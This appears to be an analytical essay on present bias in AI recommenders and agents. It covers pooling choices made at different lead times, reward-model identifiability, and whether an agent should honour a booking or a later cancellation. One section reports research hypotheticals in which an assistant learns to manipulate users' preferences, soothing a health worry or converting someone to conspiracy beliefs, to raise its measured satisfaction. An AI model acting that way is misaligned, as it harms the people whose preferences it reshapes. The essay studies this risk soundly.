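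How far ahead people look can also affect what they buy. *Remedying Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz) reports two field experiments in which thinking about long-term regret led shoppers to choose pleasurable products over practical ones and to spend more. A retailer would therefore have a commercial reason to ask customers what they will regret in ten years.

Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Eun Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, argue that researchers shouldn't equate self-control with abstaining from pleasure. By their definition, watching the action film is a failure of self-control only if it violates the viewer's own long-term goals and the viewer expects to regret it. A streaming service can't tell from a film's genre whether either condition is met.

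### Who may choose the standard

Developers often choose the standard themselves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a rubric for scoring advice about choices between an immediately satisfying option and one with a clearly better long-term outcome. An answer that clearly recommends the long-term option scores 0 ("fully aligned"), one that presents both sides without a recommendation scores 50, and one that enthusiastically recommends the short-term option scores 100.

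*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tests models on scenarios in which a goal conflicts with an immediate preference. The scenarios define the goal as the user's genuine long-term objective and give the AI the same goal. Both tests therefore assume the long-run standard, which is reasonable when one outcome is clearly better, as the rubric requires. But if the rubric were applied to the two films, it would penalize an assistant for describing both and letting the viewer decide.

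A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) considers how an AI system could meet these duties. Loyalty can mean following the client's instructions or using discretion to serve the client's best interests. Benthall and Shekman favour the second interpretation for AI because users can't give complete instructions to a complex system.

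They suggest that correcting time inconsistency may be a useful part of a fiduciary's role, and cite Puaschunder's argument that a data fiduciary may have a duty to be more rational, or even more patient, than the people it serves. A system could learn what someone values and recommend what they would choose if they discounted the future less, much as an investment adviser encourages a client to save.

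But correcting inconsistency is different from adding patience. For the viewer with a beta of 0.5, a fiduciary that raises beta to 1 overrules tonight's choice in favour of one the viewer made in advance. The very impatient viewer in the earlier example has no present bias and picks the action film on both occasions. A fiduciary that raised this viewer's delta to 1 would replace the viewer's preference with its own. It would value the documentary at 8 and the action film at 6, and so recommend the documentary, which the viewer never chooses.

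Legal rules can limit a fiduciary's discretion. Many US states have adopted the prudent investor rule, which bases trustees' decisions on modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule", under which a court might find a social media company negligent for treating engagement as a measure of its users' interests. Investors have a widely accepted measure of success in risk-adjusted returns, but people choosing a film have no equivalent. A court could therefore rule out a bad measure more easily than it could decide which film serves the viewer. Even so, a duty of loyalty would forbid the company from choosing whichever standard earned it the most money.

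A company that recommends the documentary for the viewer's own good may also be accused of paternalism. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should consider long-term effects without replacing immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. Ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures, and what benefits one person may harm others. Denton and colleagues therefore ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values.

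A service that overrides tonight's clicks can be accused of imposing the company's taste. The company's better reply is that it is following the viewer's own plan, which works only if the viewer actually made one. A service that merely predicts what the viewer would have chosen in advance can't claim the same authority. The company can also reply that it can't avoid taking a side, because a feed that follows clicks already favours tonight's preference. This is true, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative.

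Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape preferences deliberately, for example through moral education and public health programmes. But unlike a streaming service that ranks what its users see, schools and health ministries are usually publicly accountable for what they promote.

The objection is also stronger when the service removes the action film than when it puts the documentary at the top of the screen, because in the second case the viewer can still choose the action film with a click. The most defensible approach is probably to tell users which standard the service follows and let them change it. Since few people use such controls, the default will apply in most cases, and the developer will remain responsible for it.

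### When the system changes what people want

The four standards take people's preferences as given, but an AI system can change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developer has trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries does this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

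The same could happen with the films if a year of action-film recommendations made the viewer less interested in documentaries and the documentary's later benefits fell from 6 to 3. As in the earlier example, the viewer would then prefer the action film at either lead time, and its total value would be higher. The long-run, in-the-moment and unambiguous-choice standards would therefore all favour it. The viewer might sincerely endorse the new taste, but the standards would agree only because the service had changed that taste.

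Carroll and colleagues show why a system might learn to do this. In another of their examples, Bob at first rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings and plans at least three steps ahead therefore gets a higher total by converting him than by leaving him alone.

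Sticking to people's original preferences isn't a reliable solution. A therapy chatbot that did so might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that its user would otherwise have come to question. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

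Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals requires the system to do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's standard and has a similar weakness. When the possible preferences conflict as sharply as Bob's, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. A streaming service can't easily do nothing, because it has to show the films in some order, and any order may influence what people come to like.

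Kanwal and Tran would instead judge the influence itself. They want changes in a person's preferences to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound beliefs, protected from manipulation and empowering. Alice approves of her new preference, so it counts as endorsed, but it probably isn't based on sound beliefs, because the assistant soothed a worry she had good reason to feel.

The viewer's new taste for action films is harder to judge. The service didn't lie to the viewer, and people acquire tastes from their friends in much the same way. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems objectionable or desirable, depending on the story behind it. A developer therefore can't judge a change in taste from preference data alone and has to examine how the service caused it.

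## Combining choices made at different horizons

Suppose the streaming service decides to follow what people choose a week ahead. Most of its records show what people played on the night, so it has to decide what to do with them. Combining them with the advance choices in one dataset is easiest, but a model trained on all of it can learn a preference that people hold at neither moment.

### What pooling does

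The viewer in the earlier examples always picks the film with the higher value. Real choices are less regular, so suppose instead that people follow the logistic rule that reward models use, with the films' values in place of scores. With a beta of 0.5, the documentary and the action film are worth 5 and 6 tonight, so people choose the documentary 27 percent of the time. A week ahead they are worth 4 and 3, so people choose it 73 percent of the time. A reward model trained on a mixture learns the following:

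| Share of records with no lead time | Documentary's share of choices | Documentary's score minus the action film's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 36% | −0.57 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

A model trained on the equal mix treats people as indifferent, although they have a clear preference at each moment. The result also depends on the product's design. If a new home page doubled the number of advance choices in the 80 percent mixture, the documentary's share would rise from 36 to 42 percent without any change in people's tastes.

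Optimization then magnifies the error. In the standard analysis of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the developer penalizes departures from the original model. Suppose a recommender starts by suggesting each film half the time, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. After training on the 80 percent mixture, it suggests the documentary about 5 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent after training on advance choices alone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a flawed reward looks predictive during training, but optimizing for it lowers the true rate at which people accept the outputs.

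With more than two films, the pooled ranking of any two can also depend on which others are included. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, as lead time usually is. They prove that the standard training method then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

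Suppose the menu also has a comedy worth 5 on the night and 0.9 later, and people always pick the film they value more. Tonight they rank the action film first, then the comedy, then the documentary, but a week ahead they rank the documentary first, then the action film, then the comedy. In an equal mix of choices made tonight and a week ahead, the documentary and the action film each win half of their direct comparisons. The action film always beats the comedy, while the documentary beats it only in the choices made a week ahead. The action film's Borda score is therefore 0.75 and the documentary's is 0.5, so the model ranks the action film higher, although the two would tie without the comedy, which nobody ranks first.

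This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to fit them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real datasets are sparse and models have to generalize from one prompt to another, which obscures the rule. So a developer can't rely on the pooled model to follow even Borda count exactly.

### What the two choice rates reveal

If the service keeps the two kinds of record apart, it can learn more from them. Let $D$ be the documentary's enjoyment on the night minus the action film's, and let $L$ be the same difference for later enjoyment. The log-odds of choosing the documentary, meaning the logarithm of its odds, equal the difference in value:

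$$D + \beta L = -1 \quad \text{(tonight)} \qquad\qquad \beta(D + L) = 1 \quad \text{(a week ahead)}$$

The service observes the right-hand sides but not $D$, $L$ or $\beta$, so it has two equations in three unknowns. Any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 fits both choice rates perfectly. If the true $\beta$ is 0.5, the long-run difference $D + L$ is 2, but a service that assumes 0.8 gets 1.25.

The long-run difference is positive in both cases, because dividing by a positive beta can't change the sign of the advance log-odds. So under this model, advance choices show which film people prefer in the long run, but not by how much.

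The strength of a preference matters when the service has to balance one person against another. Suppose two flatmates share a screen. One has a beta of 0.5 and a long-run preference of 2 for the documentary, so their advance log-odds are 1. The other has a beta of 1 and a long-run preference of 1.5 for the action film, so their advance log-odds are 1.5. If the service adds up the advance log-odds, the action film comes out ahead by 0.5, but if it adds up the long-run preferences, the documentary does, also by 0.5.

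To identify beta, the service needs a change that affects only one part of a film's value. Adding more films doesn't help, because each new pair brings two equations and two new unknowns. Suppose the service offers free popcorn with the documentary, and the popcorn adds 1 unit of enjoyment on the night and nothing later. The log-odds of choosing the documentary on the night rise by 1, from −1 to 0. The log-odds of choosing it in advance rise by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. Beta is the second change divided by the first, or 0.5.

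This method works in principle but needs a lot of data. With 200 choices in each of the four groups (tonight or in advance, with or without popcorn), the 95 percent confidence interval for beta would run from about 0 to 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take more than 20,000 choices. The service would need only about 35 advance choices to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the 5 percent significance level, that people choosing in advance prefer the documentary.

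### Four ways to use mixed records

| Procedure | Data it needs | Signs of failure | Best case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one horizon and drop the rest | Known lead times, and enough records at the chosen one | The remaining records cover few users or few films | The chosen horizon is already well represented |
| Tag each record and train one model on all of them | A lead time for every record, with similar users and films at each | Changing the tag barely changes the predictions | The product has to serve several horizons |
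| Correct immediate choices with an estimated beta | A beta for the same people and activity, and how much of each option's benefit is immediate | Plausible betas give opposite rankings | A rough check when no advance choices exist |
| Calibrate a large log with a small paired sample | A few hundred people who make the same choices at both lead times | The correction fails on pairs held back for testing | A huge log of immediate choices and few advance ones |

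Dropping records is the simplest procedure and usually the first one a developer should try. In the 80 percent mixture, it discards four-fifths of the data, which makes random errors a little more than twice as large. That increase is often acceptable because the discarded records would bias the answer.

The remaining records may come from different people. If only keen planners keep watchlists, a model trained on watchlists will reflect their tastes. The service can check for this by comparing what planners and other users choose for immediate viewing. If planners choose more documentaries even then, part of the difference between the datasets comes from who is in them rather than from lead time. A watchlist entry also doesn't show which films the person considered and rejected.

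### Training one model on tagged records

Tagging keeps all the data and adds lead time to the reward model's input. The model learns one score for the documentary with a lead time of zero and another with a lead time of a week, and the service uses whichever it needs. Both kinds of record help the model learn what they share, such as which documentaries people like best.

The horizon tag has to vary independently of everything else. If every advance choice comes from a phone and every immediate one from a television, the model may learn how phone users differ from television viewers. Randomly assigning some users to choose in advance avoids this problem.

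When nobody recorded the lead times, a developer might try to infer the groups from the choices themselves. A single reward model fits mixed preferences poorly, so *MiCRo* (2025) describes them as a mixture of several reward models, with weights that depend on the prompt. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots. It trains several "expert" reward models and combines them according to the behaviour being judged, so that one model doesn't have to average incompatible labels, including conflicting labels from the same person.

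Methods that find groups to explain the choices may find groups that have nothing to do with time. For example, if the documentary is chosen 50 percent of the time, the population could always be indifferent, or the data could be an even mix of choices with a 27 percent chance of favoring the documentary and choices with a 73 percent chance. A developer needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, and recording a reliable timestamp is usually easier than gathering that evidence.

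Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect when a reward model's inputs are missing information. Their model estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of one number. From these ranges they calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs explain. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 when they combined the two.

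A streaming service could make the same comparison with immediate and advance choices. A sharp fall when the two are combined would be a reason to keep the tag, although it wouldn't show that present bias caused the fall.

The ranges can also guide decisions when a developer can't separate the records. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The ordinary model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that scored each response by the low end of its range. The second model was only 2 percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. For films, the same rule would favour those that people find acceptable both when choosing for tonight and when choosing in advance. This compromise doesn't suit a service that has already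 decided to follow one of those choices.

### Correcting choices with an estimated beta

A developer with only immediate choices might hope to remove the present bias by calculation. Rearranging the two equations gives the correction:

$$\text{advance log-odds} = \text{tonight's log-odds} - (1-\beta)D$$

The correction requires $D$ as well as beta. If beta is 0.5 and tonight's log-odds are −1, $D$ could be −4 and $L$ could be 6, which would make the documentary better in the long run by 2. But $D$ could also be −1 and $L$ could be 0, which would make it worse by 1. Tonight's plays could not distinguish these two cases, however many were recorded.

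*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a much more general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from what they do. Suppose a developer knows how someone discounts, observes unlimited behaviour from them, and wants to predict what they would do if they discounted differently. In almost any task that ends after a limited number of steps, some other set of values would produce the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay alike, and removing present bias changes how that step is treated. The two equations for the films avoid this problem by assuming that enjoyment comes only from watching and does not depend on when the person chose.

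A borrowed beta can give the result the wrong sign even when the service knows $D$. With a $D$ of −4 and the true beta of 0.5, the correction changes tonight's −1 to 1. With a beta of 0.9, roughly the figure for dull work, it gives −0.6. The service would then predict that 35 percent of people choose the documentary in advance, when the true figure is 73 percent. The service avoids this error if it has data on advance choices and doesn't need to calculate them.

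Estimating beta from the service's own logs is hard. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any beta and delta, some set of utilities explains a person's choices perfectly. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming that some feature affects one part of utility and not another, as the popcorn did. Even then, the paper finds that the data identify the product of beta and delta much more precisely than either factor. For example, a beta of 0.9 with a delta of 0.95 gives next week the same weight, 0.855, as a beta of 0.95 with a delta of 0.9. The two pairs differ only slightly in the weights they give to later weeks.

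Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, is more optimistic. He proves that for a sophisticated person making choices up to a fixed end date, changes in choice rates over time determine beta, delta and the utilities, and his estimator does well in simulations. The two results are compatible because his proof assumes unlimited data and a correct model, while a service has limited data and doesn't know whether its users are sophisticated. Abbring and colleagues recommend designing studies around preference reversals or people's willingness to restrict their own later choices, instead of estimating beta from ordinary behaviour.

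Completion times alone can't show whether people who finish a task near its deadline are present-biased. If many people watch a documentary on the last night before it leaves the catalogue, present bias may have led them to put it off, or they may be time-consistent and have waited in the hope of a free evening. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that for any beta, and any pattern in which people become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, some distribution of costs and benefits produces that pattern.

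Heidhues and Strack also show that an apparently harmless assumption can make a time-consistent person look present-biased. In their example, the daily cost of a task is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. An analyst who knows the average cost and its variance, but assumes a different shape for the distribution, estimates a beta between 0.56 and 0.82. Knowing what people would pay each day to keep waiting helps. In the same example, 5 days of such answers give almost no information about beta, while 20 days determine it closely if the analyst already knows delta.

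### Inferring preferences from inconsistent behaviour

A developer can infer people's values and biases together instead of fixing beta beforehand. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for a simulated person walking around a small grid looking for a meal. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives some enjoyment on arrival and some afterwards.

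At every step, the simulated person estimates the total value of each possible move, discounting later enjoyment hyperbolically. They usually choose the move they rate highest but sometimes make a mistake, as in the logistic rule for the films. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in whether they predict their own later moves correctly.

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. To infer their values, the program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and carelessness. It calculates how likely each combination would be to produce the observed route, and gives more probability to those that make that route more likely.

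This can lead to a different conclusion from counting choices. In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The program gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency concluded that they preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is indistinguishable from an even split. The survey also measured how people interpret behaviour, not whether their interpretations are right.

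In another experiment, people who had already seen signs that Alice and Beth liked the café gave temptation as the most plausible explanation for their routes. Without that background, people more often suggested other reasons, such as that Alice didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains Alice's route only if she likes the café better than doughnuts, but not so much better that she could have resisted them.

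The same ambiguity affects the films. A present-biased viewer with the values above chooses the documentary a week ahead and then watches the action film 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Someone whose preferences never change does this at most 25 percent of the time, the rate if they are indifferent and choose at random. If the service starts by considering the two equally likely, one such reversal raises the probability of present bias to 68 percent, and five weekly reversals in a row raise it to 98 percent. But the service couldn't distinguish a beta of 0.5 from one of 0.8 even after a thousand weeks, because suitable values of $D$ and $L$ make both predict the same choices.

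*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that bias can be informative when a developer has modelled it correctly. A viewer with a beta of 1 makes the same choice at both lead times, so the two equations are identical and give only $D + L$. If the service knows that a viewer's beta is 0.5, it can solve for $D$ and $L$ separately and learn that the action film is better by 4 on the night and the documentary by 6 afterwards.

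A less realistic model can sometimes lead to better decisions. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated an app that decides when to nudge people towards a goal such as physical therapy. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically. When the app had to learn how their situation worked as it went, a carefully chosen exponential model led to better nudges than the correct hyperbolic one, which missed more occasions when people needed help. The tests used small artificial environments, but they suggest that developers should judge a correction by the decisions it produces.

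Another approach uses a language model as a judge to identify labels that look biased, and gives those labels less weight. In the main test of *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, three-quarters of the training labels favoured a biased answer. A model trained on them in the usual way gave the correct answer about 2 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent after reweighting. The improvement exceeded 80 percentage points for biases that the judge detected at least 85 percent of the time, but was at most 1 point for those it detected little better than chance.

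Unlike the choice between two films, those questions had correct answers. Reweighting also can't reverse a label, so it needs some labels that already favor the other option. In the 80 percent mixture, the documentary gets more total weight only if each immediate choice counts less than a quarter as much as an advance choice.

### Calibrating a large log with a small sample

A service with millions of plays but few advance choices can collect a small sample to learn how the two kinds of choice differ. The same people need to choose between the same films at both lead times, with a control group as in the homework test. With 200 choices at each lead time, the service could estimate the shift of 2 in the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.23.

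The service shouldn't add 2 to every comparison in the log, because the correction depends on $D$. A comparison between two action films with similar benefits on the night needs almost no correction. The service could therefore ask a panel to rate how enjoyable each film is while they are watching it, then use the paired sample to estimate how far the log-odds shift for each point of difference in the ratings.

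Suppose the panel rates the action film 2 points higher than the documentary. The log-odds shifted by 2, so the correction is 1 per point. The service can then apply this correction to a sitcom and a history series that nobody in the sample compared. On the night, the log-odds of choosing the history series are −0.5, and the panel rates the sitcom 1.5 points higher. The predicted log-odds a week ahead are −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so about 73 percent of people would choose the history series at that point. The service doesn't need to estimate beta, because the sample measures its effect directly. A real service would estimate the correction from many pairs of films.

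The correction applies to the proportion of people who choose each film. It doesn't show which individual plays were lapses, so the service shouldn't use it to relabel one person's click on the sitcom as a preference for the history series. For individuals, a few of their own advance choices may be more useful. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few example comparisons, without retraining. The paper concerns differences between people, but a developer could try the same method with examples that one person chose in advance.

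A developer can also use a small sample to decide how much weight to give each record in a large log. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) first train a reward model with every record weighted equally. They then calculate how slightly changing each weight would have affected the model's accuracy on a small, trusted set of comparisons, adjust the weights and retrain. In one test, they used 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding to reweight about 155,000 general ones. The error on new technical comparisons fell from 0.663 to 0.557, on a scale where guessing scores 0.693.

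Driss and colleagues also tested how to divide a limited supply of trusted comparisons. At every budget they tried, the best results came from reserving 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. Using all of them for either purpose did worse. A service with 2,000 advance choices might start with a similar division, though the experiment concerned differences in subject and quality, not lead time.

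This method still only reweights logged plays, so at best it can pick out those that resemble advance choices, perhaps plays by people who rarely depart from their plans. If people chose the tempting option in almost every logged play, the correction based on ratings is more suitable.

Whichever version the service uses, it should hold back perhaps a fifth of the film pairs in its sample and check whether the corrected log predicts people's advance choices within those pairs. It should repeat the exercise from time to time, since the gap between plans and behaviour may shrink as subscribers gain experience.

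## Instructing an agent that will act later

An AI agent often has to resolve one person's conflicting preferences within minutes, whereas a streaming service can average its mistakes over millions of evenings. For example, someone might tell an agent on Sunday to book a 7:00 a.m. exercise class for Monday, then tell it at 6:30 that morning to cancel.

The class takes 4 units of effort at the time and gives 6 units of benefit later. The person has a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1. On Sunday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the class is worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. On Monday morning, the effort is immediate, so the class is worth 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1. By the person's long-run preferences, which put no extra weight on the present, it is worth 2. The person wants the booking on Sunday but wants to cancel it on Monday, and both preferences are sincere.

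### Strotz's three responses

Some people don't recognize such a conflict, so they keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz called them spendthrifts. People who do recognize it can bind themselves, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for misbehaving later, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

An agent can reproduce all three responses. If the agent carries out every instruction immediately, it books the class every Sunday and cancels it every Monday, and the person gains nothing.

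The agent could bind the person by picking a class that allows no cancellations, refusing to cancel, or charging a fee. Strotz's examples of binding include Christmas clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns, and asking a friend for "a good kick". Both need a second party, and few people would trouble a bank or a friend over one Monday class, but an agent could do the job with almost no effort or expense.

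The agent could plan around the person's reluctance on Monday by suggesting something easier. Suppose a gentle lunchtime class takes 1 unit of effort and gives 2.5 units of benefit later. On Sunday it is worth 0.75, less than the early class, but at lunchtime it is still worth 0.25, so the person goes. Its long-run value is 1.5, compared with 2 for the early class.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, build consistent planning into agents that learn by trial and error. Their method treats the agent at each moment as a separate player and works backwards from the last decision, looking for a plan that no later player would want to abandon. They argue that an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to re-evaluation, because circumstances may not turn out as expected.

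That is a good reason to let someone cancel when they're ill, but a weaker one when they're only reluctant, because if they're well, Monday has gone as they assumed when they planned it on Sunday. Lesmana and Pun recommend consistent planning for cases where commitment devices are unavailable or don't help, and an agent that can hold someone to a booking is itself a commitment device.

The agent's refusal to cancel the class may be a weak constraint, since the person can always phone the gym. If phoning takes 0.3 units of trouble, the person will phone, because skipping the class saves 1 unit as they weigh it on Monday. The refusal would prevent this only if getting around it took more than 1 unit of trouble.

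### Illness, locks and fees

Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He thought this was because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open.

Suppose the person wakes up ill with probability $r$, and that illness raises the effort of the class from 4 to 10. Attending while ill is then worth 6 − 10 = −4 in the long run. A locked booking, which the person can't cancel, is worth

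$$2(1-r) - 4r = 2 - 6r$$

If cancelling is free, the person cancels whether ill or well, and the booking is worth 0. The lock is therefore better only if $r$ is below 1/3.

A cancellation fee can do better than either, because it can make the person attend when well and cancel when ill. On Monday morning, attending is worth −1 to them when well and 0.5 × 6 − 10 = −7 when ill, so any fee between 1 and 7 has this effect if they feel it at once. With a fee of $f$, the booking is worth $2(1-r) - rf$. An ill person loses 4 under the lock and $f$ under the fee, so a fee in this range beats the lock if it is below 4. The best fee is just above 1.

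The agent could also allow free cancellation until 10 p.m. on Sunday and none afterwards. At that time the class is still worth 1 to someone who feels well, so they keep the booking, while someone who already feels ill cancels. If half of all illnesses show by then, the booking is worth $2(1-r) - 2r$, or $2 - 4r$.

| Arrangement | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.2 | $r$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early class, free cancellation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
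| Early class, locked | 1.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Early class, fee of 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Early class, Sunday-night deadline | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Lunchtime class, free cancellation | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

These are long-run values. On Sunday the person values each arrangement at exactly half its figure, so they rank the arrangements the same way. Anyone who judges by Monday's preference would reject this ranking, because on Monday a person who is well would rather cancel for nothing.

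With a fee of 1.5, the early class is the better choice if the chance of illness is below a quarter. Above that, the person does better with the modest plan they would keep anyway. The deadline beats this fee only if at least five-eighths of illnesses are apparent by Sunday night.

The fee also makes Monday's message easier to interpret. When cancelling is free, this person always cancels, so the agent can't tell from the request whether they are ill. With a fee of 1.5, they cancel only when they are ill, so the agent can infer from the request that they are ill without asking for proof.

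Setting the fee is harder than the example suggests. If the fee appears on next month's card statement, beta halves its weight on Monday, so it has to exceed 2 instead of 1. A fee that is too low is worse than none. Suppose the person knows they have some present bias but believes their beta is 0.6. They expect the class to be worth 0.6 × 6 − 4 = −0.4 on Monday, and ask the agent for a fee of 0.5 to be safe. On Monday the class is actually worth −1 to them, so they stay in bed and pay the 0.5, and may do so for weeks before they realize the fee isn't working.

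A completely naive person expects to attend whenever they are well, so they see only a downside in any lock or fee. An agent that offers binding only on request will therefore miss some of the people who would gain most from it. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of research on choices over time, Ericson and Laibson (2018) note that people who favour the present don't necessarily want commitment. Consistent with this, few participants in the effort experiments would pay even 25 cents to be bound. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because someone with no present bias would refuse too.

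### Which instruction should prevail

| Rule | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest instruction | New information is likely, or little is at stake | The person never carries out a demanding plan |
| Follow the first instruction | The person asked for this, the whole outcome lay ahead when they did, and surprises are rare | The agent holds someone to a plan that no longer makes sense |
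| Add a delay or a fee | Temptation and real surprises are both likely | The delay blocks an urgent change, or the fee is too low to work |
| Ask in advance which instruction will prevail | The same conflict keeps coming back, and the person knows their own habits | A naive person turns down help they need |

Following the latest instruction is the sensible default, because the person may have learned something since the first request or the agent may have misunderstood it. Most users probably expect this too. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. The survey didn't ask about instructions that change, though, and wanting the final say doesn't settle whether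 the agent should follow a person's booking on Sunday or their cancellation on Monday.

Whether an agent should hold to the first instruction depends on when that instruction took effect. Strotz thought people could divide their spending between future dates as well as anyone could for them, as long as none of those dates was close. He would have let them bind themselves if the binding began a couple of years later. He worried about decisions that bring people satisfaction now but leave them worse off later. For example, someone might tell an agent tonight to order an expensive phone on a two-year contract and to ignore any later attempt to cancel. Here the first instruction is the one given under temptation, so an agent that always obeyed first instructions would keep the person in the contract even after they reconsidered.

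A delay suits the phone contract better than a lock does. The agent could show the contract tonight and place the order only if the person still wants it the next evening. *Waiting to Choose*, a working paper that includes a field study in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested waiting periods between learning about the options and choosing one. The waiting periods made choices substantially less short-sighted, and had a larger effect than having people plan for future dates. The paper concludes that present bias can't explain this result and attributes it to deliberation. An agent might therefore help by giving people time to think, even if the time between choosing something and receiving it stays the same.

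A waiting period wouldn't fit between half past six and seven on a Monday morning, so the agent would need the Sunday-night deadline for the class. How early a deadline has to be depends on how long a period people treat as "now". In the juice experiment, 20 minutes' notice was enough to change many people's choices, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for getting out of bed.

The agent can also ask on Sunday, "If you tell me tomorrow morning to cancel, what should I do?" It could offer to cancel for free, cancel for a fee, or cancel only if the person says they are ill. The last option relies on honesty, since someone willing to lie about being ill could still cancel for free.

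The answer is also a choice made in advance, so it can't settle whether Sunday's preference deserves more weight than Monday's. But it does give the agent permission to resist Monday's preference, and a defence if it is accused of paternalism.

Such permission should be narrow and should expire. People's tastes and circumstances change, and a lock accepted in January may make little sense by June. The agent could ask for permission again every month or so, on a day when no class is imminent. It should also release the person without argument in an emergency, such as chest pains on Monday morning, whatever they agreed to earlier.

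### Written instructions and past choices

An agent can also learn what people want from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this approach with written instructions in an experiment with 267 people. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote a prompt describing how an agent should choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices, which two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. One agent saw only the participant's earlier choices, and the other saw only the prompt.

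The agent given past choices matched 74 percent of the participant's later choices, and the agent given the prompt matched 71 percent. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65 percent, so neither the past choices nor the prompt added much. An agent given two well-selected past choices did as well as one given the average prompt.

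The prompts seem to have done worse because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When Claude wrote a description of each participant based on the 13 choices, an agent using that description matched 73 percent. Claude's descriptions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

Participants also chose which of the two agents would act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent of the roughly 200 remaining participants picked the agent that predicted them better, which isn't significantly different from guessing. The sample was too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the agents apart. Still, a developer who lets users decide how to instruct an agent can't assume they will choose the method that works best for them.

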